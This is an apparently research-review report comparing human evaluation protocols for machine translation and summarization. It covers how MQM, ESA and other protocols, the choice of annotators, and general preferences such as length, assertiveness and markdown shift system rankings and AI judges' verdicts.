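WMT has moved between overall judgements and questions about particular qualities since its first contest in 2006. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) recount in *Error Span Annotation* that annotators at first rated meaning and fluency separately, then ranked translations against each other from 2008, and gave each translation a single score from 2017. Researchers have since added protocols in which annotators mark errors. They have often tried several protocols on the same translations, sometimes with different kinds of annotator, which helps to separate the effects of the protocol from those of the annotators.

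### How each protocol produces a score

| Protocol | What annotators do | A system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Score each translation from 0 to 100 | The average score |
| MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) | Mark each error and label its type and severity | The average number of penalty points, so lower is better |
| ESA (Error Span Annotation) | Mark each error as major or minor, then score the translation from 0 to 100 | The average of the 0–100 scores |
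| Best–worst choice | Pick the best and the worst of several translations | Usually the share of times it was best minus the share of times it was worst |

MQM researchers commonly use the weights that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. A major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to mark separate errors in 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it kept the ranking stable across samples while still distinguishing between systems. They chose it for statistical reasons, and readers may not find a wrong meaning exactly five times as bad as a clumsy phrase. The weight can also change which translation scores better. A translation with one major error scores worse than one with four minor errors if the weight is 5, but better if it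 is 3.

In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". The verb is wrong because *eingegeben* means "entered" in the sense of typing in a password or other data. An MQM annotator would highlight it, label it a mistranslation and probably rate it as a major error, which carries a penalty of 5 points. The wrong verb also brings the wrong auxiliary (*habe* instead of *bin*), and an annotator who marks that as another major error doubles the penalty to 10. The ESA annotator marked both words without labelling the type of error, then gave the sentence 70 out of 100.

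Another of their sentences is about transplanting collards, kale and chard. The German version turns the collards into cabbages and the chard into lard. MQM would again deduct 10 points for two major mistranslations, but the ESA annotator gave this sentence only 17 out of 100. Under ESA, annotators decide how much damage the errors do together, and marking the errors first is meant to make that decision more careful. The drawback is that their scores can also reflect things they never marked.

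### Changing the people and the protocol separately

Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers rate ten human and machine translations of WMT's 2020 texts on a scale from 0 to 6. For each language pair, six professional translators rated the same translations on that scale, and another six evaluated them with MQM. The table shows how many of the 45 pairs of translations switched order when only the annotators or only the protocol changed.

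| Comparison | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers and professionals, both using the 0–6 scale | 17 | 3 |
| The 0–6 scale and MQM, both used by professionals | 0 | 1 |

For Chinese to English, the choice of annotators mattered far more than the choice of protocol. Some of the 17 reversals are probably noise, since each passage got only one rating from crowd workers but three from professionals, and the crowd workers' averages for all ten translations were within 0.28 points of each other. But the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd workers ranked them second and seventh.

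One of the English–German translations was unusually free because linguists had produced it by paraphrasing an existing human translation as much as possible. It came last in WMT's original evaluation, fifth with the crowd workers, and third with both groups of professionals. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. That preference can't fully explain why the translation came last in WMT's evaluation, because WMT's annotators for this language pair were a mix of researchers and translators.

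Finding more errors doesn't necessarily change a ranking. Kocmi and colleagues repeated WMT's 2023 MQM evaluation of 13 sets of English–German translations with new professional annotators, who marked 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 in the original. The two rankings agreed on the order of 74 of the 78 pairs. Annotators who miss most errors can still rank systems well if they miss them about equally often in every system's output.

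The individual marks are much less dependable. When the MQM annotators repeated the task two months later, only about 30% of the errors overlapped with those they had marked before. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared independent rounds of human MQM and ESA scores. For nearly all language pairs, Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The main exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90 because about 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic and annotators gave them zero. Annotators also agreed less about minor errors than about major ones. This matters more as systems improve, because the best systems then differ mainly in their minor errors.

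### Three groups of annotators and eight Russian translations

Popov and colleagues reran WMT's 2024 English–Russian evaluation on a sample of 497 passages from news, fiction, social media and speech. They chose eight translations, one by a human and seven by machines. They compared WMT's original ESA annotations with new ones from in-house evaluators, who also used ESA, and from 13 professional linguists, who used the researchers' own protocol, RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation).

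| | WMT's annotators | In-house evaluators | Linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA, with extra examples in the guidelines | RATE |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Median time per translated passage | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |

Under RATE, annotators label each error's type, grade its severity from 1 to 5, and score accuracy and fluency separately from 0 to 100. To compare the groups, Popov and colleagues averaged the linguists' accuracy and fluency scores into one overall score. They also computed an MQM-style penalty for every group, counting severities of 4 and 5 as major errors and 2 and 3 as minor ones. The table shows their rankings by both methods.

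| Translation | Score: WMT | Score: in-house | Score: linguists | Penalty: WMT | Penalty: in-house | Penalty: linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dubformer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unbabel | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Yandex | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Online-G | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
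| Llama 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The human translation ranks anywhere from first to fourth. The same WMT annotators, judging the same passages, put it third by score but first by penalty. Their two rankings disagree on 6 of the 28 pairs. Replacing WMT's annotators with the in-house evaluators while keeping the 0–100 score reverses only 4 pairs.

The differences near the top are also uncertain. On this sample, WMT's scores form only two statistically distinct groups, one of which contains seven of the eight translations. The in-house evaluators' scores form six groups and the linguists' form seven. The new annotators therefore mostly settled an uncertain order at the top rather than overturning an established one. Their rankings could still shift a little, since the human translation moved from fourth to third by penalty when the in-house team annotated everything twice more and averaged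 the results.

Both groups used ESA, so the protocol can't explain why one found five times as many errors as the other. Popov and colleagues attribute the gap to stricter selection of annotators. However, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes WMT's 2024 annotators as professional translators, whereas the in-house evaluators needed native Russian and advanced English but not a degree or translation experience. If both descriptions are right, the group with fewer formal qualifications found far more errors.

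Time may have mattered more than qualifications, or it may have helped annotators to have the extra examples or to see all eight translations of a passage together. The evidence about time is weaker than it looks in the table, because the 34 seconds may not have been measured on the people who judged the Russian translations. Popov and colleagues cite Kocmi and colleagues' English–German trial for this figure, and it matches the median measured there.

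The linguists found even more errors, but they also differed from the in-house evaluators in training, time and protocol. Popov and colleagues say they couldn't afford to have the same people use every protocol. WMT's annotators seem to have marked real problems, since the linguists also marked 90% of them. Some of that overlap could be chance, because people who mark more text are more likely to mark the same words as someone else.

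Five of the six researchers work for Yandex, whose system is one of the eight. It came fifth in both of the linguists' rankings, so RATE doesn't favor it overall. But the paper argues that existing protocols give too little weight to fluency, and the linguists placed Yandex's system third for fluency and sixth for accuracy.

### Accuracy, fluency and a case of agreement

The linguists' accuracy and fluency rankings disagree on 8 of the 28 pairs, more than the overall-score rankings of any two of the three groups do. The human translation came third on accuracy with 80.8, behind Dubformer (83.7) and Claude 3.5 (82.4), but first on fluency with 87.1, three points ahead of Dubformer. When Popov and colleagues averaged the two qualities, the human translation led Dubformer by 0.07 points, so giving accuracy slightly more weight would put Dubformer first.

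Error counts and overall scores can also agree closely. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had professional translators evaluate 16 systems on literary translation, using both MQM and a 0–100 score. The systems were four language models, each used without revision and with three different revision methods. The evaluation covered seven language directions and more than a million translated words.

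For all four models, the methods ranked in the same order on both scores. Simply asking the model to improve its translation came first, followed by asking it to list the errors before revising, then the unrevised translation, and finally a step-by-step procedure that included research and proofreading. Across all 16 systems, the two scores ranked only 8 of the 120 pairs in opposite orders. The same annotators gave both scores, which makes agreement easier, though it didn't prevent disagreement among WMT's annotators of Russian.

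This agreement was about overall quality. On accuracy errors alone, simple revision wasn't the best method for any of the models, and it was slightly worse than no revision for three of them. Its gains came mainly from fluency, style and terminology.

For one model, DeepSeek-V3, translators also compared revised and unrevised passages side by side. On accuracy, they preferred the revised version 50% of the time and the unrevised one 16%, and judged the rest ties, even though the MQM accuracy score had fallen by 0.6 points after revision. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the side-by-side test covered only German and Spanish. Most of the revised version's lead came from Spanish, where it won 37 of the 40 comparisons without a tie, compared with 14 of 27 in German. Still, smoother wording may have made some translations seem more accurate than translators would have found them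 when marking errors.

Changing how much text annotators evaluate at once may affect rankings less than changing the question they are asked. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that ESA ranked ten translations in much the same order whether annotators evaluated passages or documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human translation shared the top group in both cases, and Laniqo came last.

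### Students and professionals judge literature

A literary translator may deliberately omit or change something to make the text work better in the new language, and an annotator counting errors may penalize that choice. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) tested several protocols on passages from classic and contemporary books in English, German and Chinese. The table shows how often annotators preferred a published human translation to the leading machine translations, which included GPT-4o's.

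| Annotators | Protocol | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Students | MQM | 42.7% |
| Students | Rating from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| Students | Best–worst choice | 82.1% |
| Professional translators | Rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |

The same students favoured the human translations about twice as often when they had to pick the best and worst. Ties in ratings or error counts probably account for some of this, because Zhang and colleagues count the human translation as preferred only if it comes out ahead. Best–worst choice forces annotators to choose a best translation, so a slight preference that would disappear on a seven-point scale still counts.

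On the 0–6 scale, professionals favoured the human translations far more often than students did. But the students rated the output of every system, including some poor ones, while the professionals rated only the leading systems and the human translations. Seeing poor translations may have led the students to give all the good ones similar marks. The sample was also small, with 68 translated passages judged by both a student and a professional across three language pairs.

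Zhang and colleagues assume that experienced human translators are better, and treat a protocol as adequate if it produces that result. Their percentages are therefore not independent evidence that the human translations were better. A protocol that rewarded some irrelevant feature of published prose would also do well on this test.

The choice of protocol and annotator had much less effect on which translations came first overall. Averaged over all passages, both students and professionals scored the human translations highest and GPT-4o second, whether they used MQM or the 0–6 scale. On the 0–6 scale, professionals rated the human translations 1.8 points above GPT-4o's, compared with 0.4 points for students.

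### Readers compare excerpts from novels

People usually read translated novels without the original beside them. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 avid readers to judge English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Each reader read the openings of two novels, about 8,000 words each, in both a published human translation and an AI one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced the AI translations by translating, reviewing and revising the text.

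Readers first rated each version on its own, straight after reading it. They rated the human translations significantly higher for smoothness and acceptability as a published translation. The human translations also scored higher on immersion and willingness to keep reading, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

After reading both versions of an opening, readers chose which one they would rather keep reading. They picked the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, or 63%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 80%. At least a day later, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words, and preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgements, or 68%.

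Only the result for short passages was statistically significant. The two percentages are so close that this is more likely due to the larger number of judgements than to a change in what readers preferred. Readers chose the AI version for between 4% and 88% of passages, depending on the novel. The two readers of the same novel agreed on which whole excerpt they preferred for only 6 of the 15 books, and on 64% of the short passages.

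Readers also highlighted good and poor wording in the short passages. In the human translations, they highlighted about 108 words per thousand as good and 43 as poor, compared with 69 and 101 in the AI translations. MQM and ESA don't record good wording, so a vivid phrase doesn't improve the error count. The number of good words minus the number of poor ones predicted the reader's choice in 691 of 755 judgements, though partly because each reader highlighted a passage just before choosing.

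After reading both versions, the readers couldn't reliably tell which translation was by AI, identifying it correctly in 17 of 30 comparisons. Yet in 28 of the 30 they preferred the version they believed to be human. They may have assumed that the better translation was the human one, or they may have liked a text less because they suspected it came from AI. Ferstler and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they didn't tell the readers which version was which or vary what the readers believed.

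## What a general preference is and how it is detected

The readers who compared translated novels did not see the originals, so their choices show how much they liked the English. That may be what matters to a publisher, but in an evaluation of accuracy or salience, liking the writing can raise scores for reasons unrelated to the task.

A thought experiment separates this liking from the rest of a score. Two groups rate the same two summaries of the bridge article on how well each covers the article shown with it. One group sees the bridge article, and the other sees an unrelated article about a hospital's new wing. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

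| | With the bridge article | With the hospital article |
|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 (plain) | 8 | 1 |
| Summary 2 (lively) | 7 | 3 |

Summary 2 still gets 3 points when it is shown with the unrelated hospital article, so those points can't reflect its fit to the article. This score means little on its own, because some people never give less than 3. But the same group gave Summary 1 only 1 point, and that summary doesn't fit the hospital article either. The 2-point difference is a general preference, a liking for an output that doesn't depend on the input it answers. If the group with the bridge article shares this preference, it raises Summary 2's score there by 2 points relative to Summary 1's, so Summary 1 leads by 3 points on fit, not 1.

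### Legitimate qualities, halos and random error

Some qualities worth evaluating don't depend on the input. For example, a grammatical summary is still grammatical when paired with the wrong article. In *HEDS 3.0*, a later version of the datasheet for human evaluations, Belz and Thomson (2024) ask researchers to record whether annotators judge an output in its own right, relative to the input, or relative to something outside the system. Their examples are, respectively, how poetic a text is, whether a generated question can be answered from the input, and whether a text is factually accurate.

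Swapping the article can't show whether a preference is legitimate, because that depends on the quality being measured. A preference for smooth prose is relevant when researchers ask about fluency, but it distorts the result when they ask about salience. The datasheet also has a category for features such as specificity, where more can be better or worse depending on the purpose, and length seems to belong there. Liu and colleagues call for "targeted evaluation", in which researchers define the quality they want to measure before they collect judgements. Researchers need that definition to tell which preferences are irrelevant.

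A general preference also differs from the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of particular qualities. Elangovan and colleagues warn that people tend to take text that is easy to read as true, which is one way a liking for fluent prose could affect a factuality score. But the halo effect can also come from how well an output fits its input. For example, an annotator impressed by a summary's coverage may overlook its bad grammar. Researchers can reduce the effect by having annotators judge different qualities in separate tasks. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that this makes the scores less correlated but costs more.

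Averaging many scores removes most random error but not a taste that all the annotators share. How far it removes personal tastes depends on how many people do the judging. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 chatbot answers, and found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. Such differences mostly average out when hundreds of people with different tastes each judge a few outputs, but if three people judge everything, their tastes can shift the whole ranking.

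### When a general preference reverses a ranking

A simple model shows how strong a general preference must be to change the order of two systems. Suppose that each score is

score = a × task quality + b × general preference + noise.

Task quality is how well the output does on the property researchers want to measure. General preference is how much annotators would like the output regardless of the input. The weights a and b determine how strongly each affects the score.

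Over many articles, the noise averages out to nearly zero. If system A leads by 0.3 on task quality and system B leads by 0.5 on general preference, the gap between their average scores is

A − B = 0.3a − 0.5b.

A leads while 0.3a is larger than 0.5b, so B moves ahead once b/a exceeds 0.6. If a is 1, A leads by 0.1 when b is 0.4, and B leads by 0.1 when b is 0.8. General preference can therefore decide the order even when it has less weight than task quality.

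A strong general preference doesn't always change a ranking. If annotators like every system's prose equally, every system's average rises by the same amount and the order stays the same. If A leads on both task quality and general preference, no positive b can put B ahead. But if A leads by only 0.1 on task quality, b/a has to exceed 0.2 to put B ahead, so even a mild general preference can reverse the order of two systems that do the task almost equally well.

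Because of noise, the measured ranking may not change exactly at the threshold. If the measured gap has a standard error of 0.1, which is plausible for 100 articles, A would still rank first in about one study in six when B's true lead is 0.1.

Two protocols will rank A and B in opposite orders if b/a is below 0.6 in one and above it in the other. But a reversal doesn't prove that b/a differed in this way, because protocols can also define task quality differently. RoSE's Ref-based annotators scored similarity to a reference, and switching to that criterion could turn A's lead of 0.3 into a deficit even if annotators' general preferences stayed the same.

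The model is also too simple because its weights are fixed. In Chen and colleagues' data, length affected ratings more when the conversation was about a controversial topic. Researchers also can't work out a and b from the scores alone, because a high score may come from either source, so they need a test that separates the two.

### Removing the input

RoSE's Prior protocol doesn't show annotators the article, so their scores should depend little on task quality. Yet their system averages correlated at 0.926 with those from annotators who saw the article.

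The Prior scores show that annotators share some tastes and which systems benefit from them. They don't measure b, the weight annotators give those tastes once they have the article. The two sets of scores could be similar even if annotators then ignored their tastes, because the systems with the most pleasing prose might also choose the most important facts.

Annotators can also guess what the missing article contains. A summary full of names, dates and figures appears to cover a lot, and often does. Chen and colleagues use the lens model, a standard psychological account of such guesses, in which people infer a hidden quality from visible cues. A Prior score may therefore reflect both how much annotators like the text and a sensible estimate of how well it did the task.

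### Swapping the input

Annotators who see an output paired with the wrong input can tell without guessing that the two don't match. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) included such mismatches in a study of what people's overall quality scores measure. Four language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the datasets' reference texts served as a fifth system.

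The researchers collected judgements on 900 outputs from crowd workers, who saw two outputs at a time. One group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two outputs with something the same model had written for a different prompt.

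The workers rated the mismatched output lower more than 97% of the time, so they weren't judging style alone. But a text on the wrong subject is the easiest kind of mismatch to notice. The same workers might not notice when a summary of the right article leaves out its main point.

In their error marks, workers correctly identified mismatched outputs as less relevant and less consistent with the prompt, and didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also marked these outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and explained that correct but irrelevant information should still count as factual.

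Some of the factuality marks may reflect a different reading of the question. An annotator who sees a lamp's description beside a kettle's specification could mark the description as false because it is false of the kettle. This doesn't explain the marks for self-contradiction, which should depend only on the response's own text. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed an early opinion of each response and let it influence their other judgments.

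This halo effect runs in the opposite direction from the one raised in RoSE. Bad fit to the input lowered scores on qualities unrelated to the input, whereas the concern in RoSE is that a liking unrelated to the input raises scores for fit. Hosking and colleagues used the mismatches only to check their annotators. To measure general preference by swapping, researchers would have to show every system's outputs with the wrong inputs and see whether some systems still scored higher. The scale would also have to let annotators distinguish between poor outputs, since annotators who give every mismatched output the lowest score can't express a preference.

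### Changing only the style

Researchers can also keep the task the same and vary the wording. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for very simple or very complex language. They also replaced the reference texts with outputs from Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with human feedback.

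Crowd workers again marked errors and rated quality, on 1,500 outputs. Because the instructions might have changed the real number of errors, the researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of outputs with an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error: workers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistent with prompt: workers | Inconsistent with prompt: researchers |
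|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers in every style. The gap was widest for assertive outputs, where the workers' rate was less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with a little over half for cautious outputs. The workers marked more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse.

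The researchers' percentages come from few outputs. They match 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers could also see how assertive each output was and knew what they expected to find. The safer conclusion is that workers marked about three times as many factual errors in the cautious outputs, although the researchers found no sign that those outputs were less accurate.

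The instructions also changed the content of the answers, not just their style. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% without an instruction. When asked how to make sloe gin, a cautious model replied that it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, while the assertive version gave a recipe for sloe gin. Anyone who wanted that recipe would rightly prefer the assertive answer for its content rather than its tone.

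The same problem affects the study's best-known figures. Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with workers' ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with their ratings of complexity. Assertive wording may make people think better of an answer, but a good answer may also seem more assertive. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine which way the effect runs. The assertiveness and complexity ratings also overlapped, because workers tended to find simply worded outputs less assertive.

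Factual errors had little weight in the overall scores. The researchers used the first experiment's data to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an output's score, with a regression that sets very weak weights to zero. Six kinds had some weight. Refusing to answer had the most, and factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt had much less. People may still care about the truth, since the workers who gave overall scores weren't told to check facts, and an error they didn't notice couldn't lower their score. The regression also relied on error marks from other crowd workers, who probably missed many factual errors too.

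Asking workers to mark errors first changed how they scored overall quality. Their scores were more closely related to the errors than those of the group that rated only overall quality. The averages suggest that this small change in protocol can affect a ranking.

| System | Overall score only | Overall score after marking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
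| References | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Four of the ten pairs are in opposite orders. Three of these reversals are probably noise, because they are among the bottom three systems, which are within 0.02 points of each other in the last column. The reversal at the top is more likely to be real. Workers marked 8.1% of Falcon's outputs as inconsistent with the prompt, compared with 3.1% of MPT's, and Falcon's score fell by 0.13 points once they had looked for such errors. In the model, the extra questions may have raised a relative to b. But the gaps between Falcon and MPT are small, and Hosking and colleagues don't test them for significance.

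Changing one feature at a time gives a cleaner comparison. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models on pairs of responses that differed in a single feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, which the reward models favoured more than people did, but only about 15% for structured responses.

So AI judges can't simply replace people in a test of general preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for a preference for markdown, the code that chatbots use to produce headings, bullet points and bold text. Five AI judges from 2024 and 2025 compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Two people then judged 30 of the same pairs.

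| Judge | Chose the markdown version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Two people, average | 57% |

The two people chose the markdown version 63% and 50% of the time, and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik gives an interval of roughly ±13 percentage points for their average, so people might have no preference for markdown or a moderately strong one. One of the two was Soumik, who knew the hypothesis and could see which version had markdown. He excluded the answers of a third person, who chose the first response every time. This is too little evidence to establish what people in general prefer, but it is enough to doubt that the 97% reflects human preferences.

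### Predicting judgements from surface features

The remaining test uses choices that people have already made. Researchers try to predict these choices from features such as length, without using the content. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) did this with EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Developers use these choices to test whether AI judges can predict what people prefer.

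One of the researchers' predictors used only the length of each description and which of seven models had written it, without the video, the sound or the words. They compared it with AI judges they had trained on the human choices. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which are similar to accuracy, and random guessing scores about 50.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs where the usually less preferred model won |
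|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Length and model | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, text, video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The predictor that saw no content did about as well as the trained judges, and giving a judge the video made no detectable difference. Length explains little of this, because the scores hardly fell on pairs of similar length. Model identity explains much more. Some models won only 32% of their comparisons and others up to 79%, so choosing the model with the better record matched people's choices on 66% of pairs. The trained judges weren't told which model had written what, but a simple classifier could identify the model from the wording 99.5% of the time, so the judges could probably recognize a model's style too.

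This is strong evidence against EmoPrefer as a test of whether an AI judge has understood the video, but weak evidence about the people who made the choices, because a model may have won 79% of its comparisons by giving more accurate descriptions. Yang and colleagues likewise write that their results don't imply that human preferences are inherently stylistic.

The last column suggests that the trained judges relied on style, but it may overstate how much. They sided with the usually preferred model on 63% to 80% of those 552 pairs. However, only one person labelled each pair. When that person made a mistake, the pair was more likely to end up in this group, and a judge who assessed the video correctly would have disagreed with the label.

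Comparing answers by the same model avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues first looked at answers by different models to the same prompt, which people had rated from 1 to 100. Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the model and other measured features. But relevance, measured by how similar in meaning an answer was to the prompt, added 3.69 points, so the ratings also depended on the prompt. People also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, and some may have been.

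They then applied the same feature weights to 17,908 pairs in which a single model wrote both answers. The weights predicted the preferred answer 54.8% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Two answers by one model resemble each other, which leaves less to predict. Still, measured features such as length and formatting seem to account for only a small part of people's choices between them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and that neither length nor similarity to the prompt separated chosen from rejected answers.

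## Whether general preferences distort judgements of the task

Length and formatting explain little of one person's choice between two answers, but a weak taste can still decide a ranking if most annotators share it. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened with the ratings people gave after reading the article. Their argument has four steps:

1. Annotators who had the article (Ref-free) rated the systems almost exactly as annotators without it did (Prior).
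2. Annotators without the article couldn't judge how well a summary covered it.
3. So something other than coverage partly determined the Ref-free scores.
4. So researchers who want to measure coverage should use a more constrained protocol, such as checking content units.

The researchers are cautious about the conclusion that taste affected the Ref-free scores, and call it a risk.

### How closely the two sets of ratings match

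Having the article made little difference to annotators' ratings, as the correlation of 0.926 over the twelve fine-tuned systems shows. When they had it, GPT-3's average rating rose by 0.04 points and the references' by 0.09, while BART's fell by 0.06, BRIO's by 0.02 and T0's by 0.09. Changes this small could all be due to chance.

The two protocols' shared format doesn't explain the match, because Ref-based used the same format and its averages were unrelated to the Prior averages. The Ref-based averages agreed much better with ACU scores, which come from yes-or-no answers, so sharing a reference mattered more than sharing a format.

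A more serious problem is that some annotators used both protocols. If they remembered a summary, they may have repeated their earlier score. Even if they didn't remember it, their personal tastes affected both averages. Either effect would raise the correlation. Using a separate group of annotators for each protocol would have prevented both.

### Four annotators' own scores

Liu and colleagues used this overlap for a small study of four annotators, who had each scored the summaries of about 20 articles. For each article, the researchers correlated an annotator's Ref-free scores with that person's own Prior scores and with the average of other people's Ref-free scores. The correlation was 0.404 with the annotator's own Prior scores and 0.188 with other people's Ref-free scores. So an annotator's scores without the article predicted their scores with the article better than other people's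 scores with the article did.

For these four people, the gap between 0.404 and 0.188 is probably not due to chance. Even if each correlation covered only five summaries, the average over about 80 sets of scores would typically vary by about 0.06. But four people are too few to represent a whole pool of workers.

The 0.188 mostly reflects low annotator agreement under Ref-free (alpha 0.22). The 0.404 is more informative, but it could have several causes besides bias. An annotator who likes names and figures may give high marks to a summary full of them, then read the article and sincerely consider those details its key points. Both scores would then reflect a personal view of what matters in news, which is a legitimate part of judging salience.

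The study also doesn't show whether the annotators' tastes were personal or shared, and shared tastes are the greater threat to a ranking. To distinguish them, the researchers could have compared each person's Ref-free scores with other people's Prior scores. If those correlated nearly as well as the person's own Prior scores, the taste would be mostly shared. The four annotators could also have repeated the Ref-free task, because we don't know how consistent their scores on it are.

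### Good writing and good selection may go together

The match between Prior and Ref-free could occur without any bias if the systems that write best also choose the most important facts.

Holding summary length fixed gives some idea of what the protocols have in common. The table shows system-level correlations before and after this adjustment, which uses the partial correlation formula given earlier. The adjusted figures and their intervals are this report's calculations from Liu and colleagues' published correlations for twelve systems. ACU scores are normalized.

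| Protocols compared | Published correlation | With length held fixed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and Ref-free | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.24 to 0.93 |
| Prior and Ref-based | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| Ref-based and ACU | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.28 to 0.93 |
| Ref-free and Ref-based | −0.25 | 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.88 |
| Prior and ACU | 0.05 | 0.56 | −0.06 to 0.87 |
| Ref-free and ACU | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.31 to 0.79 |

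Prior and Ref-free still correlate at 0.74, so a shared preference for long summaries isn't the only reason they correlate. The remaining correlation could reflect another shared preference, perhaps for a certain style, or the actual quality of the summaries.

The correlation of 0.86 between Prior and Ref-based suggests that annotators' general preferences at least partly reflect quality. Preferences unrelated to content would be unlikely to favour the systems closest to a reference that the Prior annotators weren't shown.

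The adjusted correlation of 0.58 between Ref-free and Ref-based scores, which suggests that their conflict was largely about length, depends heavily on the correlation between length and Ref-based scores. That correlation was −0.55 and could easily have been weaker with other systems. If it had been −0.30, with the other figures unchanged, the adjusted correlation would be only 0.03.

MatchSum and BRIO-Ext, the two systems that copy whole sentences, are among the three in this sample with the longest summaries, so holding length fixed also removes some of the effect of copying. Length can't explain GPT-3's reversal with BART, since their summaries were equally long.

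### Whether longer summaries cover more

The preference for longer summaries may also have been partly justified, because systems that wrote longer summaries tended to include more of the references' facts. Across the twelve systems, average length correlates at 0.76 with the raw ACU score (again calculated from the published averages). GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and contained 44.5% of the references' facts, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and contained 36.4%.

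A reference has about 11 facts, so GSum's 22 extra words covered only about 0.9 more of them. The rest of those words may have been padding or important points that the reference left out, and counting content units can't distinguish between the two.

Annotators seem to have favored longer summaries more strongly when they could see the article. If they liked length only as a matter of taste, one might expect the article to weaken this preference by giving them something better to judge by. On single summaries, length had a correlation of 0.431 with Prior scores, given without the article, and 0.545 with Ref-free scores, given with it. The true difference is probably larger, because Ref-free scores were noisier and noise weakens correlations. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability estimated earlier gives about 0.55 for Prior and 0.80 for Ref-free.

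Annotators may have checked the summaries against the article and found that the longer ones covered more. Or they may have found a dozen summaries too tiring to check and treated length as a sign of coverage. Hosking and colleagues warn that annotators look for shortcuts and tend to judge by superficial properties when others take more effort to check. The instructions should have discouraged both habits somewhat, since they asked whether a summary contained all *and only* the important points.

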